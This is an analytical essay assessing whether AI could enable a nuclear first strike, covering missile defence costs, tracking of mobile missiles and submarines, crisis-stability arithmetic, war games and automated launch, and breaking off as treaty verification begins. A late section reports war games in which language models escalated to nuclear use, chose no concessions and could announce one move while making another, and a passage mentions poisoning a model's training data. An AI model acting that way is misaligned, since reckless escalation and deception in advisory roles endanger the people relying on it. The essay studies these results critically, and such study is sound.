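In his 2026 blog essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI could let the United States or China carry out a first strike in the mid-2030s that left the victim unable to retaliate effectively. He considers whether this is technically feasible, not whether a leader would order it. In his view, the necessary technology has been known for decades, but building enough of it has cost too much and taken too long. AI could remove that obstacle by doing most of the design, programming and engineering.

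His argument needs all of these premises, or nearly all:

| Premise | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| By the mid-2030s AI does most programming and much design work | Plausible, and perhaps cautious |
| Either the United States or China is far enough ahead to build before the other responds | Doubtful |
| The victim is at peacetime alert, with mobile missiles in their garrisons and most submarines in port | True today, but the victim can change it quickly |
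| Warheads arrive before the victim's leaders can order a launch | Plausible for missiles fired from nearby submarines, with or without AI |
| The attacker can find nearly all the submarines at sea | No state is known to be able to do this |
| Better guidance allows much smaller warheads, so that leaders find the death toll tolerable | Uncertain |
| Cheap missile defence stops whatever survives | Weakest |

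Missile defence is the weakest premise because so much depends on it. Pimpale says it makes the scheme viable, since every other step will miss something. Missile defence also requires a price that nobody has come close to reaching.

It also conflicts with the assumption of surprise. Pimpale admits that a state could hardly hide thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival that watched them go up would have years to send its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, so the attacker would no longer face a force at peacetime alert. Pimpale also considers an open build-up, in which the weaker state sees that it would lose and gives in without a war. This doesn't depend on surprise, but it gives the weaker state all the time it needs to prepare.

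An attacker would also need many warheads. Pimpale cites a 2006 calculation by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that an American strike on Russia's fixed targets would need 2,890, nearly twice as many as New START allowed the United States to deploy. Better accuracy would reduce the number needed, but an attacker might still have to load many more warheads onto its missiles, and its rival might notice the loading.

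Pimpale's claim about guidance is more about politics than destruction. He cites a 1986 study that estimated an attack on American silos would kill 2 million to 15 million people through fallout. He argues that with errors of only 10 to 15 metres, very small warheads would be enough and deaths might fall to tens of thousands. He thinks AI could deliver that accuracy because much of the work is signal processing and warhead software. But for a warhead that coasts for 1,500 seconds to land within 10 metres of its target, its total velocity error must be less than 0.007 metres per second. A long-range missile that accurate would probably have to correct its path late in flight, which would take new hardware and new flight tests.

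### What the shield would cost

Pimpale estimates that building and launching 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion. He assumes that each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to build and $100 a kilogram to launch. The other column uses his figures for today's Falcon 9 rocket and his inflation-adjusted figures for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American project of the 1980s.

| | Pimpale's estimate | Existing or past prices |
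|---|---|---|
| Launch | $10 billion | $160 billion |
| Building the interceptors | $10 billion | $88–147 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | about $250–310 billion |

Most of the savings on launch would come from larger reusable rockets, which SpaceX is developing anyway, so AI accounts for only part of the difference. Pimpale's $100,000 figure for the interceptors is a guess. He reasons that AI would do nearly all the intellectual work and that mass production would cut the remaining costs.

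Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, expect several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors to cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars up front, plus the cost of replacing satellites as they fall out of orbit. Pimpale's constellation is larger than any of theirs, yet his price is near the bottom of their range. His price is even further below the Congressional Budget Office's. Its 20-year figures work out at roughly $23 million per satellite, if each lasts five years, compared with Pimpale's $200,000 including launch.

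He is more pessimistic than the Budget Office about how many interceptors the shield would need, though. He assumes 10,000 in orbit for every missile it must stop at once, and the Budget Office assumes 780. If the Budget Office's figure is right, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 130 missiles instead of ten.

The constellation would weigh 100,000 tonnes. Falcon 9 carries about 17 tonnes at a time and flew about 165 times in 2025, so launching the constellation at that rate would take about 35 years. A rocket that carried 100 tonnes would need 1,000 flights, and then 200 a year to replace satellites as they fell out of orbit.

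Factories would have to make 55 to 90 interceptors a day to finish within the three to five years that Pimpale allows. SpaceX took more than six years to launch 10,000 Starlink satellites, which, unlike interceptors, don't have to hit a target. Pimpale calls mass production the largest technical uncertainty in his argument, because factory workers have much of the necessary knowledge and nobody has written it down for an AI to learn.

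Software can't change the orbits of space-based interceptors either. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*, each interceptor can cover only a region several hundred kilometres across, so even with perfect software, stopping a few missiles would take hundreds or thousands of satellites.

Software would help more with ground-based interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of each from $70 million to about $3 million, and that enough of them could stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 320 warheads, each warhead's chance of getting through could be no more than about one in 3,000. At the 55 per cent success rate of current American interceptors, that would take 11 shots per warhead, or about 3,500 in all. If better software raised the rate to 80 per cent,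 it would take five per warhead.

That calculation treats every miss as independent, but if the software mistakes a decoy for a warhead, all the shots go to the wrong object. Two MIT researchers argue in *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026) that decoys make it highly unlikely that any interceptor will hit a warhead in mid-flight, wherever the interceptor is based. Pimpale proposes telling decoys from warheads by nudging each object with lasers in orbit, because a light decoy would change course slightly and a heavy warhead wouldn't. American researchers studied this idea in the 1980s, but no country has put such a system into service.

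### Finding missiles that move

Russia and China keep some of their long-range missiles on trucks. The owner's protection is that a truck moves, and the searcher's difficulty grows quickly with the time since anyone last saw it. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within these areas:

| Time since the last sighting | Area to search |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 2,000 sq km |
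| 5 minutes | about 55 sq km |
| 1 minute | about 2 sq km |

Roads reduce the area that has to be searched. Pimpale says that radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night, now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. The United States plans to start launching a satellite constellation in 2028 that would follow moving vehicles much more closely. Pimpale thinks a state could build continuous coverage today without AI.

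AI would help mainly in sorting the images, because no human staff could check a million vehicles every few minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 launchers among a million lorries, and a program flags 99 per cent of the launchers and 0.1 per cent of the lorries. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries, so only 9 per cent of the vehicles it flagged would be launchers. If a better program flagged the same launchers but only 0.001 per cent of the lorries, that share would rise to 91 per cent.

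The launchers' owner could undo this improvement with decoys. If each launcher had nine decoys that the program could not distinguish from it, the share of correct reports would fall back to about 10 per cent. Decoys require money and crews, but they cost much less than satellites.

An attacker also has to find nearly all the launchers at the same moment. If it has a 98 per cent chance of locating each of 50 launchers, its chance of locating all of them is only 36 per cent.

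Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied whether radar satellites the United States was then planning could track China's DF-31 missile. He concluded that the missiles might not survive, because the United States had so many warheads, but he doubted that the satellites could track them persistently. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a model application for research money, says people overrate such satellites, since a radar set to detect moving vehicles misses parked ones and another setting covers only a small area at a time. More satellites reduce that problem, and computing has improved a great deal since 2007, so Li's doubts are weaker now.

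Pimpale concedes that a defender could deploy the cheapest countermeasures within months: covering remote roads with metal mesh to block radar, adding cloth to block cameras, and sending out decoys. The attacker might then use satellites that detect engine exhaust, and the defender could seal the covered roads. Eventually, he argues, the mobile force would resemble the expensive shelters that the United States considered for the MX missile and abandoned, and it would no longer be cheap, which was what made trucks attractive.

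Pimpale is probably right about the expense, but the missiles could still deter an attack. If 100 launchers were hidden among 1,000 shelters, an attacker aiming two warheads at each shelter would need 2,000, more than New START allowed either side to deploy. The defender would also have learned to deceive the program, and its designers would have few pictures of a real wartime dispersal to train it on. The attacker's best chance would come before the defender put up the mesh, so Pimpale stresses building the satellites in secret, perhaps by hiding the radar in a constellation that carries internet traffic.

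### Finding submarines

For the United States, whose land-based missiles are all in silos, the submarines at sea matter most. Submarines are much harder to find than trucks because radio waves and light don't travel far through seawater.

During the Cold War the US Navy had considerable success tracking Soviet submarines. It listened with microphones on the sea floor between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the submarines had to pass on their way to the Atlantic, and sent ships, aircraft and its own submarines to follow up. The admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said he had known exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Submarines have since become much quieter. In 2018 a retired senior naval intelligence officer doubted that the Navy could be sure of finding even China's, which analysts consider noisier than Russia's.

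Navies can also detect a silent submarine by sending out sound and listening for the echo. Pimpale gives the range of such sonar as 50 to 100 kilometres. Covering 50 million square kilometres, a little under a third of the Pacific, would take about 1,600 ships at the longer range, and each would give away its position.

Other methods of finding submarines have physical limits that better software can extend only slightly. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times as sensitive to work at ten times the distance. A satellite laser can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud or ice. Radar satellites can look for the wake, which is faint unless the submarine is shallow or fast.

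Pimpale hopes that AI will combine many weak signals and direct fleets of underwater drones to find submarines. Combining signals would work best if the detection methods failed independently. But a submarine that dives deeper and slows down becomes harder to detect by its wake, by its heat and with laser light, so the methods would tend to fail together.

He is also fairly optimistic about neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits. No shielding can stop them, but nearly all of them pass through a detector too. He points to a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with only three kilograms of material, whereas older detectors weighed thousands of tonnes. But that detector stood about 20 metres from the reactor of a large power station. At 100 kilometres, the same reactor's neutrinos would be 25 million times sparser, and a submarine's reactor is much smaller.

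Experts disagree about whether new technology will favour submarines or those searching for them. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and drones favour the searcher. A 2025 study by Stefanick examined the emerging technologies in more detail and concluded that submarines would gain more from them over the next 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right if both sides advance together. His own argument depends on one side having a large lead in AI, and he concedes that no nation today could plausibly find all of another's submarines.

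The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea. If China had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of eight, it would have a 43 per cent chance of finding them all, and a single submarine it missed could fire dozens of warheads. The United States would have an easier search, because China and Russia keep their submarines in defended waters near home, but its ships and drones would have to get past those defences.

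### Hiding a new arsenal

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write of a technological arms race for "(in)visibility". They mean a race between governments that might build their first nuclear weapon in secret and the inspectors and intelligence agencies trying to catch them. It isn't about tracking missiles or submarines. They score the two sides' abilities on an abstract scale:

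RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the ability to hide a weapons programme, D is the ability to detect one, and RAI is the hider's relative advantage. P starts at 20 and D at 50 because detection is thought to be well ahead today. P grows along a smooth curve, steep at first, because companies improve AI for commercial reasons and a model that is good at science also helps a weapons designer. D rises in jumps, usually after a crisis, as when inspectors gained new powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If P doubled every three years and D stayed at 50, P would overtake D after about four years.

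Allison and Herzog say that their model is a way to organise thinking, not a forecast, and that its starting values are their own judgement. They also list several ways AI already helps detectors, including analysing satellite images and telling earthquakes from nuclear tests, so the model may understate how much detectors benefit.

The model doesn't transfer well to the great powers' existing forces. There the hider and the searcher are both rich militaries that can buy the same commercial AI, so neither has to wait for a committee of inspectors to agree on new equipment. The point about uncertainty still applies, because when two abilities both change fast, the gap between them becomes hard to predict even if it starts out large.

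### Turning a lead into an advantage

Whether a lead in AI becomes a nuclear advantage depends on whether it lasts longer than the building work. These are Pimpale's own estimates:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Attacker builds a system to find submarines | 2–4 years |
| Attacker builds a missile defence | 3–5 years |
| Defender covers roads and fields decoys | weeks to months |
| Either side brings new submarines into service, even with advanced AI | 5–7 years or more |

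He estimates that the United States now leads China by about seven months, but he says that the lead could easily reverse and is very unsure which country will end up ahead. He expects one of them to pull ahead eventually, because governments are likely to guard AI secrets more closely, and its lead to grow as better AI helps to build the next generation. But he also describes how quickly ideas have spread between laboratories so far. A seven-month lead would be too short for anything in the table except the defender's cheap measures.

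Pimpale's strongest reply is that past arms races often ended because both sides found them about equally expensive. If AI made production much cheaper for only one side, that side could keep racing after the other ran out of money.

His own prices allow a rough check. A $20 billion shield that can engage ten missiles at once costs $2 billion per missile. Each Sentinel costs about $350 million, so a rival could still add missiles nearly six times more cheaply than the leader could add interceptors. If a first strike destroyed 85 per cent of the new missiles, however, each survivor would have cost about $2.3 billion, and the shield would be slightly cheaper. The shield is therefore cost-effective only if the first strike works, but the leader needs the shield to strike first safely. The rival would regain the cost advantage by putting its new missiles where the strike is less likely to reach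 them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike becomes tempting:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

V* is the smallest prize that would make the strike worthwhile, I is the cost of preparing it, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim. With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, V* is 1,020 when π is 50 per cent, 122 when it is 90 per cent, and 20 when it is 99 per cent. Anything that raises π, such as better tracking, sharply reduces V*.

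The paper contrasts this with a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its model assumes, without showing, that the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate, so fear of retaliation would not restrain anyone. Pimpale thinks such dominance is possible, but he says the winner would need years of launches and factory work to achieve it.

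Rivals can't observe π, so they have to act on what they fear it might become. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once AI makes missiles and submarines easier to locate, every nuclear power has to assume that its own forces are less safe, and will move toward launching at shorter notice. China protested strongly over a much smaller change, when the United States placed a missile-defence battery in South Korea, partly because, according to Pimpale, it feared the system could help to tell Chinese warheads from decoys.

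A weaker state could also attack the AI itself. Pimpale discusses sabotaging the computers that train a model, stealing the finished model, or planting bad examples in its training material so that it gives subtly wrong advice on, say, lasers. He thinks such efforts could delay the leader by several months in total. Fear of sabotage would also make military engineers check AI's work more carefully, slowing the leader even if nobody had tampered with anything.

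A weaker state has the strongest reason to react early with the systems that take longest to build. In Pimpale's timetable, a new submarine takes at least five years, and he thinks the leading state could have a missile defence in three to five. China or Russia would therefore order submarines too late if it waited for proof that the defence worked, but ordering them now would mean responding to a defence that the United States may never build.

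## Effects on crisis stability

Crisis stability concerns confrontations, when leaders may have only hours or minutes to act and must use the forces and software they already have. By contrast, a weak state that fears a future missile shield has years to order more submarines.

### When going first looks better

Suppose a leader can strike now or wait. Striking first costs F, because some of the rival's weapons survive and hit back. Waiting costs nothing if the crisis passes, and W if the rival strikes first. If the leader puts the chance of a rival attack at p, waiting costs pW on average, so striking looks better when:

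p > F/W

With F at 95 and W at 100, the leader would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking first. Two countries with plenty of submarines at sea are roughly in this position, because going first would save either of them very little. If new software cuts F to 60, perhaps by finding more of the rival's mobile missiles or blocking some of its launch orders, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. A leader who thinks an attack is 70 per cent likely would now strike instead of waiting, even though the rival's intentions haven't changed.

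Software can also lower the threshold by raising W, because it can make leaders doubt their command links. A country that could neither retaliate nor defend itself after an attack would be at the attacker's mercy, so leaders with these doubts have more to fear from waiting.

| Situation | F | W | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can retaliate | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| Software edge over the rival | 60 | 100 | 60% |
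| Doubt about one's own command links | 95 | 120 | 79% |
| Both the edge and the doubt | 60 | 120 | 50% |

Each leader also has to guess what the other is thinking. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If Moscow learns that Washington's threshold has dropped from 95 to 60 per cent, it has reason to think an American attack more likely, which brings it closer to its own threshold even if neither government wants a war.

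### Where leaders may depart from the arithmetic

The model assumes that one person makes one decision, knows the possible losses and wants to minimize the average loss. Real leaders can also alert their forces, telephone the rival or give way. These choices change p, because a rival may take an alert as a sign of a coming attack.

Nobody can measure p. The Soviet Union tried to compute something like it with VRYAN, a program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that officials fed the program selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

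The costs are just as hard to use, because figures of 95 and 100 both stand for national ruin and a leader may see no difference worth acting on. Many leaders would also count responsibility for starting a nuclear war as a cost. If that added 45 to an F of 60, the total would exceed W and no value of p would justify a strike. The simple model leaves out the nuclear taboo, which is political scientists' term for the shared refusal to use nuclear weapons.

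Leaders can also err by being too certain. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reviews research suggesting that misplaced certainty starts more wars than uncertainty does. Suppose a cyber attack has an even chance of working, and F is 60 if it works and 95 if it fails. A careful leader would use the average and wait until an enemy attack seemed more than 77.5 per cent likely. A leader who felt certain that the cyber attack would work would strike once an enemy attack seemed more than 60 per cent likely.

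### Doubt that retaliation will work

In 1987 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, warned that the superpowers might fear so much for their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first. Digital networks give leaders new reasons for that fear. A hacker might block the order to retaliate, the satellites that carry it might fail, or a missile shield might stop the few warheads that survived a first strike.

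Lindsay warns in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that cyber operations against nuclear command could also cause organisational breakdown and confused decisions. A government in that state might misjudge both p and W.

Instead of striking first, leaders can put forces on alert, give lower commanders authority to launch if they lose contact, or automate the launch. Each of these measures reduces the pressure to fire at once but makes a mistaken or unauthorised launch more likely. In a hypothetical case where 50 commanders hold launch authority and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of using it wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch over a 30-day crisis is about 14 per cent.

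An intruder who can block an order to retaliate can probably also block an order to attack first, so a leader who distrusts the network should raise F as well as W. The threshold might then hardly change.

### Less time to check

Extra time lets a leader find out more before deciding. A leader who thinks an attack is 70 per cent likely, with F at 60 and W at 100, would lose 60 by striking now and 70 on average by simply waiting. If a satellite pass over the rival's bases could show whether the rival was preparing to attack before it fired, the leader could check first, then strike and lose 60 if it was, or lose nothing if it was not. The average loss would be 42, so checking is by far the best choice.

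If the rival might fire before the check was finished, the leader would still do best to check unless the chance of this happening exceeded about 64 per cent, in which case striking at once would be better. Software competition can lower or raise this chance, because faster processing shortens the check but faster attack planning lets the rival fire sooner. A state that speeds up its own forces may therefore leave its rival too little time to learn that no attack is coming.

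Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a civilian example of machines acting too fast for their supervisors to respond. Automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a country would not recover from a mistaken nuclear launch.

### An attack on a shared satellite

The United States' missile-warning satellites can detect both intercontinental attacks and short-range missiles fired at its bases and ships. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese commanders would therefore have a conventional military reason to blind the satellites. Doing so would also deprive the United States of part of its warning of a nuclear attack, a problem known as entanglement.

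James Acton's 2018 article *Escalation Through Entanglement* describes a danger he calls misinterpreted warning, in which the victim of an attack on a shared system takes it as preparation for nuclear war. The article also describes a damage-limitation window, in which a state that is losing its sensors may feel that it must attack its rival's nuclear forces while it can still find them. American strikes on Chinese or Russian command posts could create the same pressures in Beijing or Moscow. Hacking adds to the problem because the victim may mistake spying for an attack.

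Blinding a satellite is stronger evidence of a planned nuclear strike if the satellite serves only nuclear forces than if it also serves conventional ones. Suppose American leaders first put the chance that China is planning a nuclear strike at 5 per cent, and that a China with such a plan would blind the satellites 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a China fighting only a conventional war would blind them 20 per cent of the time if they served both purposes, but only 1 per cent of the time if they served nuclear forces alone. Once the satellites were blinded, the leaders should raise their estimate to about 17 per cent in the first case and about 81 per cent in the second.

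| Satellites serve | Chance of an attack on them | Chance of a nuclear plan, given an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional forces | 23% | 17% |
| Nuclear forces only | 5% | 81% |

An attack on satellites with both nuclear and conventional uses is weaker evidence of a nuclear plan than an attack on nuclear-only satellites, but it is more than four times as likely to happen. The worst case is a leader who treats the shared satellites as if they had no conventional use. That leader would put the chance of a nuclear plan at 81 per cent instead of 17 and wrongly pass the 60 per cent threshold.

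No nuclear power is known to have attacked another's warning satellites. The closest real case is a Ukrainian drone attack in May 2024 that damaged a Russian missile-warning radar at Armavir. The Washington Post reported that American officials had told Ukraine they were concerned. Russia did not respond as if a nuclear attack were coming, but this is only mildly reassuring because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia could have interpreted the same damage from an American missile quite differently.

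### RAND's verdict on conventional command systems

RAND Europe's September 2026 study for the British Foreign Office covered only non-nuclear command systems and the means of attacking them, but its findings are relevant to nuclear forces because nuclear and non-nuclear systems are entangled. RAND Europe judged the current balance of trends "potentially destabilising".

The researchers accept that resilient, widely distributed command systems can strengthen deterrence by helping a defender respond. But they think dependence on commercial networks, automation whose workings users can't see, and pressure to decide faster may outweigh this benefit. States that doubt their command systems and ability to retaliate would survive an attack could then have a reason to strike early.

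They also expect attacks on command systems to disrupt forces more effectively than they control them, and often to be hard to trace. Jamming a satellite link is much easier than sending false orders through it. A commander who loses the link may not know whether an enemy caused the failure, let alone which enemy or why.

Differences between political systems are another source of error. According to RAND, democracies often prefer distributed authority and human oversight, while more centralised states may put more trust in tightly controlled, automated chains of decision. Each could misread the other. For example, an alert triggered automatically by a sensor report might look to the other side like a leader's decision to prepare for war.

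RAND defines strategic stability more broadly than Edward Warner did, as a condition in which no state thinks it can gain a decisive advantage through force. Under this definition, a trend could be destabilising because it makes a conventional attack more attractive, even if it doesn't make nuclear use more likely. RAND used expert judgement to assess the direction of several trends, and did not estimate how much the danger has grown.

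### Human teams with a cyber weapon

Schneider and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence on how people behave when software seems to offer a nuclear advantage. They ran one war game twelve times, in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina, with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 per cent of the players were American, most were experienced professionals, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

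Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country facing an equally strong nuclear rival. In the first crisis, the rival stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, which was more violent, the rival invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 kinds of action. Nobody played the rival, and a team's choices in the first crisis did not affect the second.

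The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the rival from launching, one was told that the rival had the same access to its launch system, one had both the weapon and the weakness, and one had neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the opening crisis | Nuclear use after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
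| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the opening crisis. If the four groups were about the same size, the percentages in the last column represent roughly six teams and three teams. That difference could easily be due to chance, but all nine teams would have had the weapon by chance less than 1% of the time.

In the simple model, the weapon lowers F and the weakness raises W, so both should encourage a first strike, but only the weapon seemed to do so. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the opening crisis and 48 per cent after the invasion said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some said they doubted their own weapons would fire, which fits the point that distrust of the network raises F as well as W.

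Having the cyber weapon also led teams to make wider attacks. After the invasion, 82 per cent of teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both the weapon and the weakness. Of the 43 teams that planned to destroy or disable the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyber attack on its command system, and 19 combined that attack with conventional operations such as air strikes. A rival that saw the conventional operations might well conclude that a nuclear strike would follow.

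Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. The evidence is mixed, because they had told the players that the weapon had a high probability of success. But they described the weakness in nearly the same words, and players took it less seriously. Stronger evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon still wrote one into their plans after the invasion.

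Because the researchers assigned the weapons at random, the game is decent evidence that a cyber advantage makes people bolder, but it is a poor guide to how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. Unlike real leaders, the players risked nothing and faced no live opponent. They also had an implausibly strong weapon, which the researchers chose to test the extreme case. One player who pushed for a nuclear strike reported being overruled and "impeached" by the rest of the team.

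### AI models playing national leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used language models instead of people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced its own and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Sometimes the simulation replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident. It informed only the side that had the accident, so the opponent couldn't distinguish it from a deliberate step.

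Payne found that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be slightly too high, because his category includes every option above tactical use, and two of those are only threats against cities. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two an accident turned a lesser nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. When one side took a nuclear-level step, including mere threats, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

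Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, wrote that experiments of this kind had produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. The 95 per cent is not directly comparable with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons after the invasion, because the games were different lengths. A human team made one decision in that crisis, whereas Payne's models might make a dozen or more each. If two sides each made 12 independent decisions with a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use every time, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 90 per cent of games. Payne cites a more direct comparison, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

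The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but the score had no separate penalty for destroyed cities. In one scenario, the instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, while hesitation meant "total annihilation". In the simple model, those instructions correspond to a low F, a very high W and a p close to 1, which make striking first the better choice.

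Payne's finding about deadlines is more relevant to decision time. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from positioning nuclear weapons near the front to threatening cities. A model that seems safe when it has plenty of time may behave very differently when it doesn't. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including threats of invasion and regime change, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

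Other AI war games have had different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players avoided war at first, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations, and League and Dawson argue that nobody knows where AI escalation comes from. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found, in an Arctic war game for NATO defence attachés, that AI could make a state behave too rationally by leaving out its leaders' psychology and its political volatility.

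These games show how particular models behaved under particular instructions, and newer models may behave differently. The results matter most if officials begin to ask such models for advice in a crisis. They reveal little about presidents, who, unlike the models, have their own lives, families and voters to consider. The human war game had no AI advisers and Payne's had no human players, so neither tested people advised by AI, the arrangement governments are most likely to adopt. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experiments on how AI influences people making hard decisions.

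### Whether automation makes threats believable

Some human teams with a weak command system wanted to hand the launch decision to a machine and tell their rival, hoping to discourage an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government might do the same to get its way in a conventional war.

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because a country that carried it out would risk its own destruction. A machine's decisions don't reflect that risk unless somebody programs them to. Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and one throws away the steering wheel to prove that he can't swerve.

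Suppose a government values resisting a threat at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should resist if it thinks the chance of war is below 1 per cent. If automation raised its estimate of that chance from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the expected loss would rise from 5 to 20 and it would give way.

To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and had warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. Each was randomly assigned to read a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones and made respondents more willing to give in.

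Automation had a smaller effect. The 2026 article states without qualification that it made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but the earlier paper calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" across the three groups. Compared with a vague threat, the automated one also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. A state that used such a threat could therefore win a crisis but face better-armed rivals in the next one.

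Automated launch also endangers the state that adopts it. If the system has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of launching by mistake, the chance over a 30-day crisis is about 3 per cent. That is an expected loss of 30 on the same scale, while the prize is worth perhaps 10. A hacker could cause a mistaken launch, as could a false alarm with no one like Stanislav Petrov to question it. Members of the public thought accidents more likely with an automated system than with people in charge, but members of Parliament did not.

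A government would also have to convince its rival that the machine was on and that nobody could turn it off, whereas survey participants can simply be told that it exists. The government would be tempted to keep a secret off switch, and its rival would suspect this. If both sides automated, neither could back down to avoid a war.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin advocate automation for deterrence rather than coercion. They have argued that the United States needs an automated response system to guarantee retaliation, because new weapons leave leaders so little time to respond. But a system built to retaliate could also back a threat during an invasion, and a rival couldn't tell which use its owner intended just from knowing it existed. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are no reason to build one.

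### Software that steadies a crisis

In the simple model, software can also reduce the pressure to strike. If resilient links guarantee that an order to retaliate will get through, W falls back from 120 to 100 and the threshold rises from 79 to 95 per cent. The same links raise the rival's F, because its first strike would no longer prevent retaliation. If W were no higher than F, no estimate of p would favour a first strike.

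Percolation theory, which Schneider applies to nuclear networks, gives a rough idea of how much damage a network can take. A large network with randomly placed links breaks up under random failures when only a fraction 1/k of its nodes remain, where k is the average number of links per node. A network averaging two links per node breaks up after about half its nodes fail, and one averaging four breaks up after about three-quarters fail. Real command networks are smaller and less random, and an attacker who targets the hubs needs to destroy far fewer nodes.

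Better warning helps when it gives leaders time to check whether an alarm is real, as in the example where checking cut the expected loss from 60 to 42. It helps much less if a government uses the extra minutes to plan a faster launch.

Uncertainty about a cyber attack can restrain the attacker too. In the opening crisis of the human war game, 45 per cent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used it, but only about half as many did so if they also had the weakness. Teams that held back often feared retaliation, and one worried about unintended effects. After the invasion, however, nearly all the teams with both the weapon and the weakness attacked. This caution seems to weaken as a crisis escalates and leaders need it more.

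Cyber operations may also give leaders a less violent choice than bombing. Many players said they picked the cyber weapon because it seemed less escalatory. That belief is plausible for an attack on an ordinary military network but dangerous for an attack on nuclear command, because the victim would feel the loss of its deterrent even if the attack was quiet.

Schneider and colleagues recommend more resilient networks partly because they would make attackers less sure of success. This works only if attackers know about the improvement. A government that strengthens its networks in secret protects its ability to retaliate, but a rival who believes an old vulnerability still works may take the same risks as before. Publishing enough detail to convince the rival could help it find a new vulnerability.

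## Whether limits on software can be verified

Under a treaty on nuclear software, each side would have to show that its programs stayed within agreed limits without revealing how to defeat them. Past treaties mostly avoided this problem by limiting objects that satellites could photograph and inspectors could count.

### What past treaties counted

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers. A silo is hard to hide, so each side could check the other with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or conceal launchers from them.

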